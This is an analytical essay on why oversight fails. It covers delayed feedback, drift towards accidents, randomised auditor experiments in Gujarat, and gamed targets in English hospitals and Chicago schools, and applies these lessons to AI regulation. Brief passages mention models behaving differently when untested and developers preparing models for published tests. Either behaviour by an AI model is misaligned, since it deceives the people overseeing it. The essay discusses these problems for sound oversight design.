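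When disasters are rare, overseers can learn from smaller failures, which are more frequent. According to the law article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, civil aviation, which has become steadily safer over decades, meticulously tracks failures that kill nobody. Near misses can serve the same purpose if people treat them as warnings rather than as proof that the system works. Experimenters have directly studied how people interpret them.

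### The capability trap

Quick feedback can mislead an organisation too. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to ask why so few companies benefit from programmes to improve how they work. An hour of production yields output today, while an hour of maintenance or training yields none today but keeps later hours productive. A team that needs more output immediately can get it by skipping maintenance and training, and its equipment and skills will hold up for a while.

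In a hypothetical example, a team spends 20% of its time on upkeep and produces 80 units a month. When it stops all upkeep, its output rises to 100 units a month, then falls by 5% each month.

| Months since the team dropped upkeep | Output that month | Total gain or loss compared with 80 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +20 |
| 1 | 95 | +35 |
| 2 | 90 | +45 |
| 3 | 86 | +51 |
| 4 | 81 | +52 |
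| 5 | 77 | +50 |
| 10 | 60 | −18 |

Output drops below its old level of 80 in the fifth month, but cumulative output stays ahead until the tenth. A manager who moves to a new post after nine months leaves with a good record. Her successor can't reverse the decision without first lowering output further. If the team returned to spending 20% of its time on upkeep in the fifth month, for example, output would fall at once from 77 to 62 and recover only as the upkeep took effect. Slower decay makes the mistake harder to see. At 1% a month, output would stay above 80 for almost two years.

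Managers credit the early gain to their own firmness because they cannot see where it came from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee, so they apply pressure. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see six extra hours and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate threefold how much the pressure increased effort.

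The later loss then looks like a new problem. People usually look for causes close in time and place to the effect, so managers notice the operator producing defective parts rather than the cut in maintenance months earlier. They blame the staff again and increase the pressure, which pushes out whatever maintenance remains. Employees help to hide the problem. At one company Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would come to light first. Companies also promote people who rescue failing projects, so in time the senior managers are people who built their careers on emergencies.

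The best evidence that organisations can escape the trap comes from maintenance at the chemicals company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team of its managers built a simulation of the trap and turned it into a game, so that staff could experience several years of decline or recovery in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. But the plants were not randomly assigned, so the adopters may have had better managers to begin with. At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, before pumps began to last much longer between failures. Managers persisted because the game had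 prepared them for costs to rise first.

None of these cases involved AI, but the same mechanism can operate wherever upkeep competes with output and neglect takes time to show. An AI company's upkeep includes keeping its safety tests current, monitoring how people use its models and documenting what engineers have changed. A team that skips this work for a launch will probably meet its deadline, and may not learn what it lost until somebody has to investigate a failure.

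### Drift towards the safety limit

In the capability trap, output eventually falls, which gives the organisation a late signal, but safety can decline without one. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described people at work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and employees find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures push activity towards the accident boundary, and usually nobody can see where that boundary lies.

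Backup protection helps to hide the decay of safety checks. Suppose a company uses three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of dangerous faults, and ten such faults arise every year. One fault in a thousand gets past all three checks, which means an accident about once a century. If staff quietly stop doing one of the checks, the company can expect an accident every ten years. It saves money immediately and will probably notice no difference for several years. If a second check lapses, it can expect one every year. Rasmussen concluded that under constant cost pressure such defences are likely to decay systematically. The people responsible for one check may not know that colleagues elsewhere have relaxed another, so each shortcut looks harmless to the person who takes it.

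For this reason Rasmussen thought that investigators learned little from the usual search for whoever made the final mistake. He concluded from court reports that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge happened because competitive pressure had moved organisations towards an accident, not because unrelated errors coincided. Without the final mistake, another would very likely have set off the accident later. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced this drift in a simulation, confirming that such pressures are enough to cause it in principle. The simulation does not establish how strong the pressures are in a given company, and Rasmussen's cases are all organisations that had accidents.

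Rasmussen doubted two popular remedies. A wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only while it lasts. He preferred to show staff where safe operation ends and let them practise working near that limit. For a company with three checks, this could mean planting faults on purpose and counting how many each check catches. Thirty planted faults would quickly expose a check that staff had stopped doing, whereas waiting for accidents to reveal it could take a decade. But planting a dangerous fault requires knowing what one looks like, and with a new technology often nobody does.

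### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The car was one of his examples. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was plain, cities, jobs and habits depended on the car.

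The Collingridge dilemma implies that, in the formula for feedback delay, the length of the last two stages depends on the first. The longer detection takes, the more people and businesses come to rely on the technology, and the longer decision and correction then take. Waiting a year for better evidence can therefore delay correction by more than a year.

Collingridge advised societies to keep control of technology by choosing kinds that let people discover and undo a bad decision quickly and without great loss. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI data centres show all four signs, but a company can alter the software running in them within hours. Collingridge also warned that competition makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on getting ahead along one path and stop exploring others.

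*Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on forty years of environmental and safety regulation to argue that the dilemma is real but often milder than Collingridge suggested. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way, as car engines did. Regulators could tell what exhaust would do without understanding every new engine, and they caught up even though they began reducing car emissions only after millions of cars were on the road. The article counts catching up as success only if the damage has not become irreversible in the meantime. It finds control harder when the way a technology causes harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and loosely defined.

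General-purpose AI at least partly fits all three of those descriptions. But many of its harms are familiar. A regulator who understands discrimination in lending can test a bank's AI model for it without waiting to find out what else such models might do.

### Seven weeks and six years

The faster a technology develops, the more it changes during a delay, and AI development has sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of what AI models can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led this index for roughly a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

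The month of government access before release under Trump's June order is shorter than the seven weeks between changes in the lead, but at that pace the lead would change about seven times between annual audits. Detailed rules take even longer. Rasmussen cites a 1996 estimate that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate rules for workplace hazards. The lead would change about 45 times in six years.

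This comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because the lead passes between companies and no single company replaces its best model every seven weeks. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one, and no more dangerous. The rate of improvement is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a one-year audit cycle now covers almost twice as much improvement as before.

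Legislators can save time by writing general duties instead of detailed rules. American law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and lets them decide how. Such a duty can apply to new technology from its first day. It speeds up the regulator's decision, but it doesn't help anyone detect hazards that are not yet recognised.

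AI developers can reply that a fast cycle also allows fast correction. A carmaker must get every faulty vehicle back to a garage, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once. In the example of the diagnostic tool, however, instant replacement would cut the delay only from twelve months to ten. Most of the benefit would come from also learning of the harm and deciding how to respond quickly. If each took no more than a week, fewer than 5,000 patients would be exposed instead of 120,000.

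How much fast updates help depends on the harm. Users see at once that a chatbot has stopped answering, but a rejected job applicant cannot tell that a model marked her down unfairly. Someone who does notice a harm must also report it to a person with the authority to act. Even then, a quick update does not help if the damage is permanent. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, or undo a death. When a harm is visible, reported and reversible, speed is an advantage, and releasing early and fixing often may be better than a long review. The delays that AI companies have disclosed give some idea of how often those conditions hold.

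Frequent releases also make earlier experience less relevant. Suppose a company sees 100 cases a week in which a particular serious failure could occur, and replaces its model every seven weeks. If no evidence carries over from one version to the next, even a perfect record cannot bring the upper bound on the risk below 3/700, or about 0.4%. If one model stayed in use for a year without a failure, the bound could fall below 0.06%. Some evidence does carry over, but engineers have to judge how much, and that is harder when they have changed the model, its filters and the rules for its use all at once. Levinthal and March describe one way for an organisation to learn from such confusing experience: hold some parts still while changing others. For an AI developer, that would mean changing less in each release.

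## Experiments on auditors, incentives and judgement

A researcher can test whether auditors favour whoever pays them by changing who pays some auditors, chosen at random, and leaving the rest alone. The two groups will be alike on average in honesty, skill and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change. Experiments like this on real inspections are rare because a regulator has to agree to them, but the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, agreed to two.

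### Who pays the pollution auditor

Gujarat contains three of India's five most polluted rivers. Official inspections appeared to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

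The court added safeguards. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams must renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator can strike it off for a false report. A plant that submits no audit risks closure. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. The low price of audits also suggested this. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost about 40,000. An auditor could hardly take and analyse all the samples for the price plants paid.

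The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had three protective features from the start:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept her.
- Central payment: a common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, whatever the auditor reported.
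- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The 50% of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next 25% earned 40,000 and the remaining 25% earned 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

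Late in that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, where auditors did not know that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones from the same plants. The table combines eight pollutants, and its percentages are approximate because they come from adding up regression estimates.

| Readings | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Difference |
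|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Within the legal limit, new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it), old rules | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it), new rules | 18% | 9% | 9 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this to about 5%. The misreporting was clearest for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors working under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the dust limit and 73% as just below it, but the re-checks found only 19% just below the limit and 59% above it. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking too good.

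Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the re-checkers did not, so a plant might also run its filters properly only on the day of the audit. That could explain some of the gap under the old rules, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because plants under the new rules also knew when their auditor was coming and had more reason to run their filters properly that day.

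The same audit firms reported more honestly under different incentives, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms with themselves, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to appear compliant under the new rules than under the old ones.

### Whether the plants polluted less

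About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had submitted no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution hardly changed. One measure of water pollution is the oxygen that a plant's waste uses up as it decays. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, this averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

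The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's files suggest this was because they were the most likely to be punished. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Better audits helped the regulator notice violations, but plants responded only where they expected it to act, and those slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

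The size of the improvement depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

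### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the features as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately, and because they doubted that some would work alone. If the plant still chooses its auditor, she benefits from a reputation for leniency, even if a central fund pays her or her work is re-checked. If a lottery assigns her but the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, she still has reason to invent the readings.

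Evidence on the separate effects of the reform's parts is weaker. Auditors reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules from the first season, a year before the accuracy bonus began, so the reform had an effect even without the bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the rise.

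The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. After surprise re-checks began at plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had one reported more accurately at such plants, presumably because they realised their work might be checked. Higher fees alone probably did little, since firms that earned more from the reform kept underreporting pollution at their other plants. Nobody has measured the separate effects of random assignment or central payment, so an audit scheme that adopts only one of these features may not get Gujarat's results.

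The experiment also lasted only two years, during which the researchers ran the lottery and raised the money. A permanent scheme would need someone independent to do both, and over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Random assignment has another drawback when auditors need a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields such as financial auditing, an assignment may need to last more than a year. Auditors of AI companies may also need longer assignments, because a tester who changes clients every few months might never learn how a company's systems fit together.

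### Why more inspections did little

Gujarat's regulator also employs its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment that doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra inspections by lottery. Those plants complied only slightly more.

The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose, which concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Officials inspected some of these plants as often as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. If 5 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, for example, 20 random inspections will find one on average, while officials who know the district might find three or four with the same number. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen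 by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends partly on the model's assumptions.

Random choice improved the audits but weakened the inspections. Under the old audit rules, the plant chose its auditor and could look for a lenient one, whereas officials chose which plants to inspect and used what they knew to find polluters. A lottery removes both the chooser's self-interest and the chooser's knowledge, so it helps only when the self-interest does more harm than the knowledge does good. A captured regulator might use the same freedom to leave its friends alone. An agency could guard against this by letting officials choose most inspections and assigning the rest by lottery, since the random results would show what the officials were missing.

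Discretion is also less useful when officials know little about where to look. Gujarat's inspectors had visited many of these plants before, and plants that pollute heavily tend to keep doing so. Officials who oversee AI have a shorter record to work from, and the system they inspected last year may no longer be in use.

### Bias without intent

Auditors sometimes mislead knowingly, as when they report a reading without taking a sample. They may also favour the client without noticing when they make judgements, such as what a company is worth or whether a risk is acceptable. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They use the theory to partly explain a series of American financial scandals.

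*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants studied information about a fictional company and estimated its value. Some acted for a buyer, who would want a low figure, and others for a seller, who would want a high one. Each participant gave a public estimate and a private one, and the researchers rewarded them for making the private one accurate.

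Participants' private estimates also favoured the client, even though they were paid for accuracy. Someone who was only trying to please the client would be expected to drop the bias in those estimates. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

Laboratory participants work for an imaginary client for about an hour. They have no professional licence to lose, which might make them less careful than real auditors, but they also have no long-standing friendship with the client's finance director, which might make them less biased. The experiment supports the claim that bias can arise without intent, but these differences make it a poor guide to how large the bias is in practice.

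If the bias is sincere, threatening to punish fraud will do little, because the auditor does not think she is committing any. Asking her to try harder to be objective may not help either. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally is more promising, because it weakens the auditor's tie to the client before she forms a judgement. A re-check can also catch an error whether or not she meant it.

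The Gujarat auditors reported much more accurately when their incentives changed, which is evidence against the view that auditors cannot become impartial. But they were mostly reading instruments, and testing an AI model often requires more judgement. A tester who has to decide whether each of 200 ambiguous answers is harmful can improve a model's score considerably by giving the model the benefit of the doubt, and can defend every decision in good faith.

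### Paying for what managers can count

Experiments on pay have tested the multitask model's prediction that a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied Chinese factories whose managers observed the quantity of each worker's output but not its quality. Some workers received a new bonus for quantity. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge.

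The results depended on how the workers were already paid. In the 2013 version of the study, Hong and colleagues reported that workers on a flat wage produced much more once they could earn the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers on piece rates, who were already paid for each item, produced only slightly more, and their quality did not change, probably because piece rates had already given them a reason to favour quantity.

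The worst damage therefore occurred under flat pay, which the multitask model recommends for work that is hard to measure. If this pattern holds more widely, a company would be taking a particular risk by adding a bonus for meeting launch dates to its safety engineers' salaries. However, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) notes that most earlier studies had not found such sharp evidence of a trade-off. The effect is real in these factories, but bonuses elsewhere may not always produce it.

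An experiment with teachers in Kenya comes closer to the original debate about paying for exam results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) evaluated a programme that rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' test scores. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (2008), by the same researchers, explains that a lottery assigned 50 of 100 rural schools to the programme. To stop schools from raising their average by losing weak pupils, the programme gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

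Scores rose on the exams that determined the rewards but not on unrelated exams. According to the published version of *Teacher Incentives* (2010), teachers held more test preparation sessions, while their attendance and the homework they set stayed the same. Pupils lost their advantage after the programme ended. The penalty for missing exams, which was meant to reduce dropout, also improved only what was measured, since more pupils sat the exam but just as many dropped out of school.

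This differs from what happened in the Chinese factories. The Kenyan teachers did not assign less homework or miss more school, so the programme seems to have added exam coaching without visibly displacing other work. The harm was that officials who looked only at the rewarded exams would have overestimated how much the pupils were learning.

Both experiments revealed this because they included the unrewarded second measure that Campbell's law calls for. An overseer of AI could get such a measure by keeping some tests secret from the developer and comparing their results with those of the published tests. A large gap would suggest that the developer had prepared the model for the published tests.

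### Lucky escapes and slow results

An honest overseer with good information can still draw the wrong lesson from it. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, is easy to misread. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a fictional space mission who had made questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third.

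Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although only luck separated him from failure. In another part of the research, participants decided whether to take a risk with a vehicle on Mars. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to go ahead. They appeared to feel safer because previous risks had turned out well.

The missions were imaginary, and a real manager who might lose her job or see people die could be more cautious. Still, the result suggests that recording near misses may not be enough. A report may be more useful if it describes what would have happened with slightly worse luck, not only that no harm occurred, though this experiment did not test this.

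People also make worse decisions when the effects are delayed. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Ernst Diehl and John Sterman (1995) had participants manage the stock of a simulated business. They varied how long decisions took to have an effect and how strongly those decisions fed back into later sales. Participants did markedly worse as the delays grew longer and the feedback grew stronger, because they gave too little weight to both.

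An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A shopkeeper wants 100 items in stock and has 60, so she orders 40 more, which take four weeks to arrive. Her regular deliveries match her sales, so the gap stays at 40 while she waits. If she checks the shelf each week and orders another 40 each time, she will have ordered 160 items by the time the first 40 arrive. Her stock will eventually reach 220 because she counted the shelf correctly but ignored the orders already on their way.

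A regulator could make the same mistake by tightening a rule, seeing no improvement for several months and tightening it again before companies have had time to comply. The earlier models of slow feedback mostly predicted that overseers would act too late and do too little. This experiment suggests that they may also do too much and then have to reverse course. But the participants had a correct count of their stock, while an overseer of AI may have to act on incomplete reports of harm, so her task is probably harder than theirs.

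### What the Gujarat method needs

Running a similar lottery among AI developers would be difficult because there are few of them. Suppose 10 developers worked under new audit rules and 10 under the old ones, and each developer under the old rules had a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. Over ten years, the group under the old rules would average one accident. If the new rules halved the risk, the other group would average half an accident. Chance would easily hide a difference that small. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as false statements in audit reports, and infer the effect on accidents.

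Even a false statement is hard to identify unless somebody can establish the truth. In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring dust in the same chimney with similar equipment and comparing the result with the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Pollution varies from day to day, but auditors and re-checkers agreed on what they were measuring.

Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports how often a model gives a particular wrong answer to a fixed set of questions, a second auditor can repeat the test on the same version of the model. Randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and re-checking their work could plausibly make such reports more honest, much as it did for pollution reports.

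Many of the risks that worry people most have no agreed measure. Two auditors may disagree about whether a model would give a terrorist useful help, or whether it would behave differently when nobody was testing it, and no measurement can show which of them was too lenient. They may also agree because they used the same inadequate test. A bonus for matching the re-checker, which probably helped in Gujarat, would then reward them for making the same mistake.

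Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports it. Planted faults could test AI auditors in the same way, just as they can test whether a company's own safety checks still work. The regulator would know what the auditors should find and could check their reports against it, at least for faults that engineers already recognise.

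## Administrative records of gamed targets and lenient regulators

Few regulators will run a lottery like Gujarat's, so researchers usually have only the records that schools, hospitals and inspectors kept for other purposes. These records don't show which entries were altered. Researchers therefore look for patterns that honest work is unlikely to produce, such as an unusually large number of results just inside a limit, or they compare officials who handled the same cases under different incentives. Without a lottery, the main danger in these comparisons is that the groups also differed in some way the records don't show.

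### A spike at eight minutes

From 2001 the Department of Health rated each English health service organisation, or trust, on about 50 kinds of target and published the result as a star rating. Managers of trusts with few stars faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which also measured performance but without star ratings or direct penalties.

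England's reported results improved sharply. In March 2003 almost no English patients on waiting lists had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent over four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. Ambulance services had been instructed since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Even the worst service reached nearly 70% once star ratings depended on the target.

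The comparison cannot separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of anything else that changed only in England. More seriously, much of the data came from the trusts whose ratings depended on it. A health inspectorate found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" late responses to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but the suspect services had a spike just before eight minutes. For example, if a service would be expected to log 80 responses between seven and eight minutes and 70 between eight and nine, but its records show 120 and 30, staff have probably moved about 40 late responses to under eight minutes.

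A spike can also have an innocent cause. The King's Fund, a British health policy institute, cites an analysis of English emergency departments in which 66% of the patients admitted to a ward were admitted in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Among all emergency patients, 21% left the department in those ten minutes. Some staff may have falsified times, but others could see the clock and hurried to find a bed. An ambulance driver in traffic can't as easily time an arrival to meet a target, so the ambulance spike is stronger evidence of falsification.

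Researchers can also compare the official record with a source that staff do not control. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. Patients may misremember their wait or count it from an earlier point than the hospital does, so the 19-point gap is not a measure of cheating. The survey figure had been 69% two years before, which suggests that waits did get shorter, though by less than hospitals claimed.

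Ambulance services could also improve their records by changing which emergency calls they classed as life-threatening. The share classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures, but nobody audited the data systematically. They note that a suspicious reader could conclude that the government chose not to audit because it did not want to undermine its own good news.

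In the most harmful case they report, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is a clear example of the multitask problem, and the hospital's waiting-time figures did not show the harm.

### Why the emergency target did less harm

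Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for such harm from the four-hour emergency target. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found large reductions in waiting between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted. This does not refute Bevan and Hood, because a search across all hospitals can miss abuses at a few of them. However, a collection of abuses cannot establish what happened to the average patient. Kelman and Friedman also did not rule out side effects that nobody had predicted.

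The later study *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) did find that the target distorted medical decisions, and that patients benefited anyway. It used the pile-up of waits ending near four hours to estimate how the target changed care. The target cut the waits it affected by 21 minutes, doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and deaths fell by 14%. These estimates depend on inferring how long each group of patients would have waited without the target, which no hospital recorded.

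Since doctors both shortened waits and admitted more patients, either change could have saved lives. According to a summary on VoxEU, an economics site, deaths fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives, though the researchers do not claim that the comparison proves it.

The emergency target and the eye clinic's target both rewarded speed. In an emergency department, waiting can itself be dangerous, so the target measured something close to what mattered, and the patients whom staff hurried along benefited. In the eye clinic, new patients benefited at the expense of people already under treatment. The ambulance target also measured something important, but crews and controllers could alter the recorded times. A target therefore seems safest when delay itself causes harm, no other patients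 compete for the same staff, and the times are recorded by someone other than the staff being measured.

A deadline for reporting AI incidents would meet the first of these conditions but might not meet the last. Suppose a regulator gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident after discovering it. Quick reports would be useful, but the company would decide when it had "discovered" the incident. To check, the regulator would need the time of the first internal alert as well as the time of the report.

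### Reporting a trainee at the right moment

The timing of records was also open to manipulation in a large American job training programme set up under the Job Training Partnership Act. Local agencies earned awards based partly on how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme, and managers had some choice over when to record a trainee as having left.

An example with invented figures shows why an agency might choose when to report unemployed trainees. The agency needs a 60% employment rate for the year to earn its award. So far it has reported 100 trainees, 65 of them with jobs. Another ten have finished their courses but are still unemployed. If it reports them now, its rate drops to 59% and it loses the award, so it reports them next year instead. If 70 of the first 100 had jobs, it could report all ten now and still reach 64%. If only 40 did, it would already have lost the award,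 and might as well report the ten now so that they don't count against it next year.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, asked whether such gaming only moved numbers between years or also used up time that staff could have spent helping trainees. They found that it made the programme worse at achieving its true goal. This is evidence against the defence, often made by managers, that this sort of gaming is harmless bookkeeping.

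The researchers may have misunderstood what the agencies were paid for, and this is the main threat to the inference. States adapted the federal reward rules, and Courty and Marschke later wrote that earlier studies, including their own, had relied on federal guidelines that gave an incomplete and possibly misleading picture. If a state used a different threshold, a delay that looks like gaming under the federal rule might have been routine.

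In *A General Test of Gaming*, the same economists proposed a test that does not require direct evidence of gaming. A researcher measures the correlation between a performance figure and the organisation's real goal before and after people are rewarded for the figure. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the figure without serving the goal. The economists' data from a public organisation fitted this prediction. An AI regulator could use the test only if it had separate evidence of how safe the systems were and had collected a safety measure for some time before attaching rewards to it, which most agencies do not do.

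### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

When a teacher changes her pupils' answers on a test, her class makes an unusually large gain that year and a poor one the next, because the pupils have not learned what their scores suggest. The answer sheets may also contain odd patterns, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions from pupils who missed the easy ones. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched for both signs in Chicago's school records from 1993 to 2000, which held every pupil's answer to every question. The records covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year's class separately.

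To find suspicious swings in scores, they ranked each class's gain against all others on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

swing = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class ranked at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81, or 1.71. If a good teacher raised the class to 0.95 and it still ranked at 0.60 the following year, its total would be only 1.06. A separate score combined four measures of how odd the answers were.

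Either sign can arise by chance, but the two seldom do so together. If they were unrelated, about 2.5 classes in every 1,000 would fall in the top 5% on both. In Chicago about 13 in every 1,000 did, and most of the excess is probably cheating. At this cut-off, Jacob and Levitt estimate that 1.1% of classes cheated on any one test, after allowing for a slight correlation between the signs among ordinary classes. They estimate that 3.4–5.6% of classes a year cheated on at least one of four tests, depending on the cut-off.

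The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers altered answer sheets to test their method, it detected only 4% of cases in which a teacher had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% when the teacher had corrected six answers for half the class. False accusations were rare. The method flagged a simulated good teacher who achieved the same improvement as the second cheating teacher 2% of the time.

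The method's main weakness is that it assumes how honest classes would look. In 2002, Chicago's school authorities gave the researchers a rare chance to check this assumption. A few weeks after the annual test, they retested more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives average gains since the previous year, in test points. The average reading gain for all Chicago classes was 14.3 points.

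| Classes, as identified before the retest | Gain on the original reading test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept everything they had gained when they were retested. This is not explained by the possibility that pupils might have tried less hard the second time, or by the fact that very high scores tend to fall on any retest. The groups had only 17 to 39 classes each, but the differences between them are large. School authorities used the results to begin disciplinary action against several teachers and other staff.

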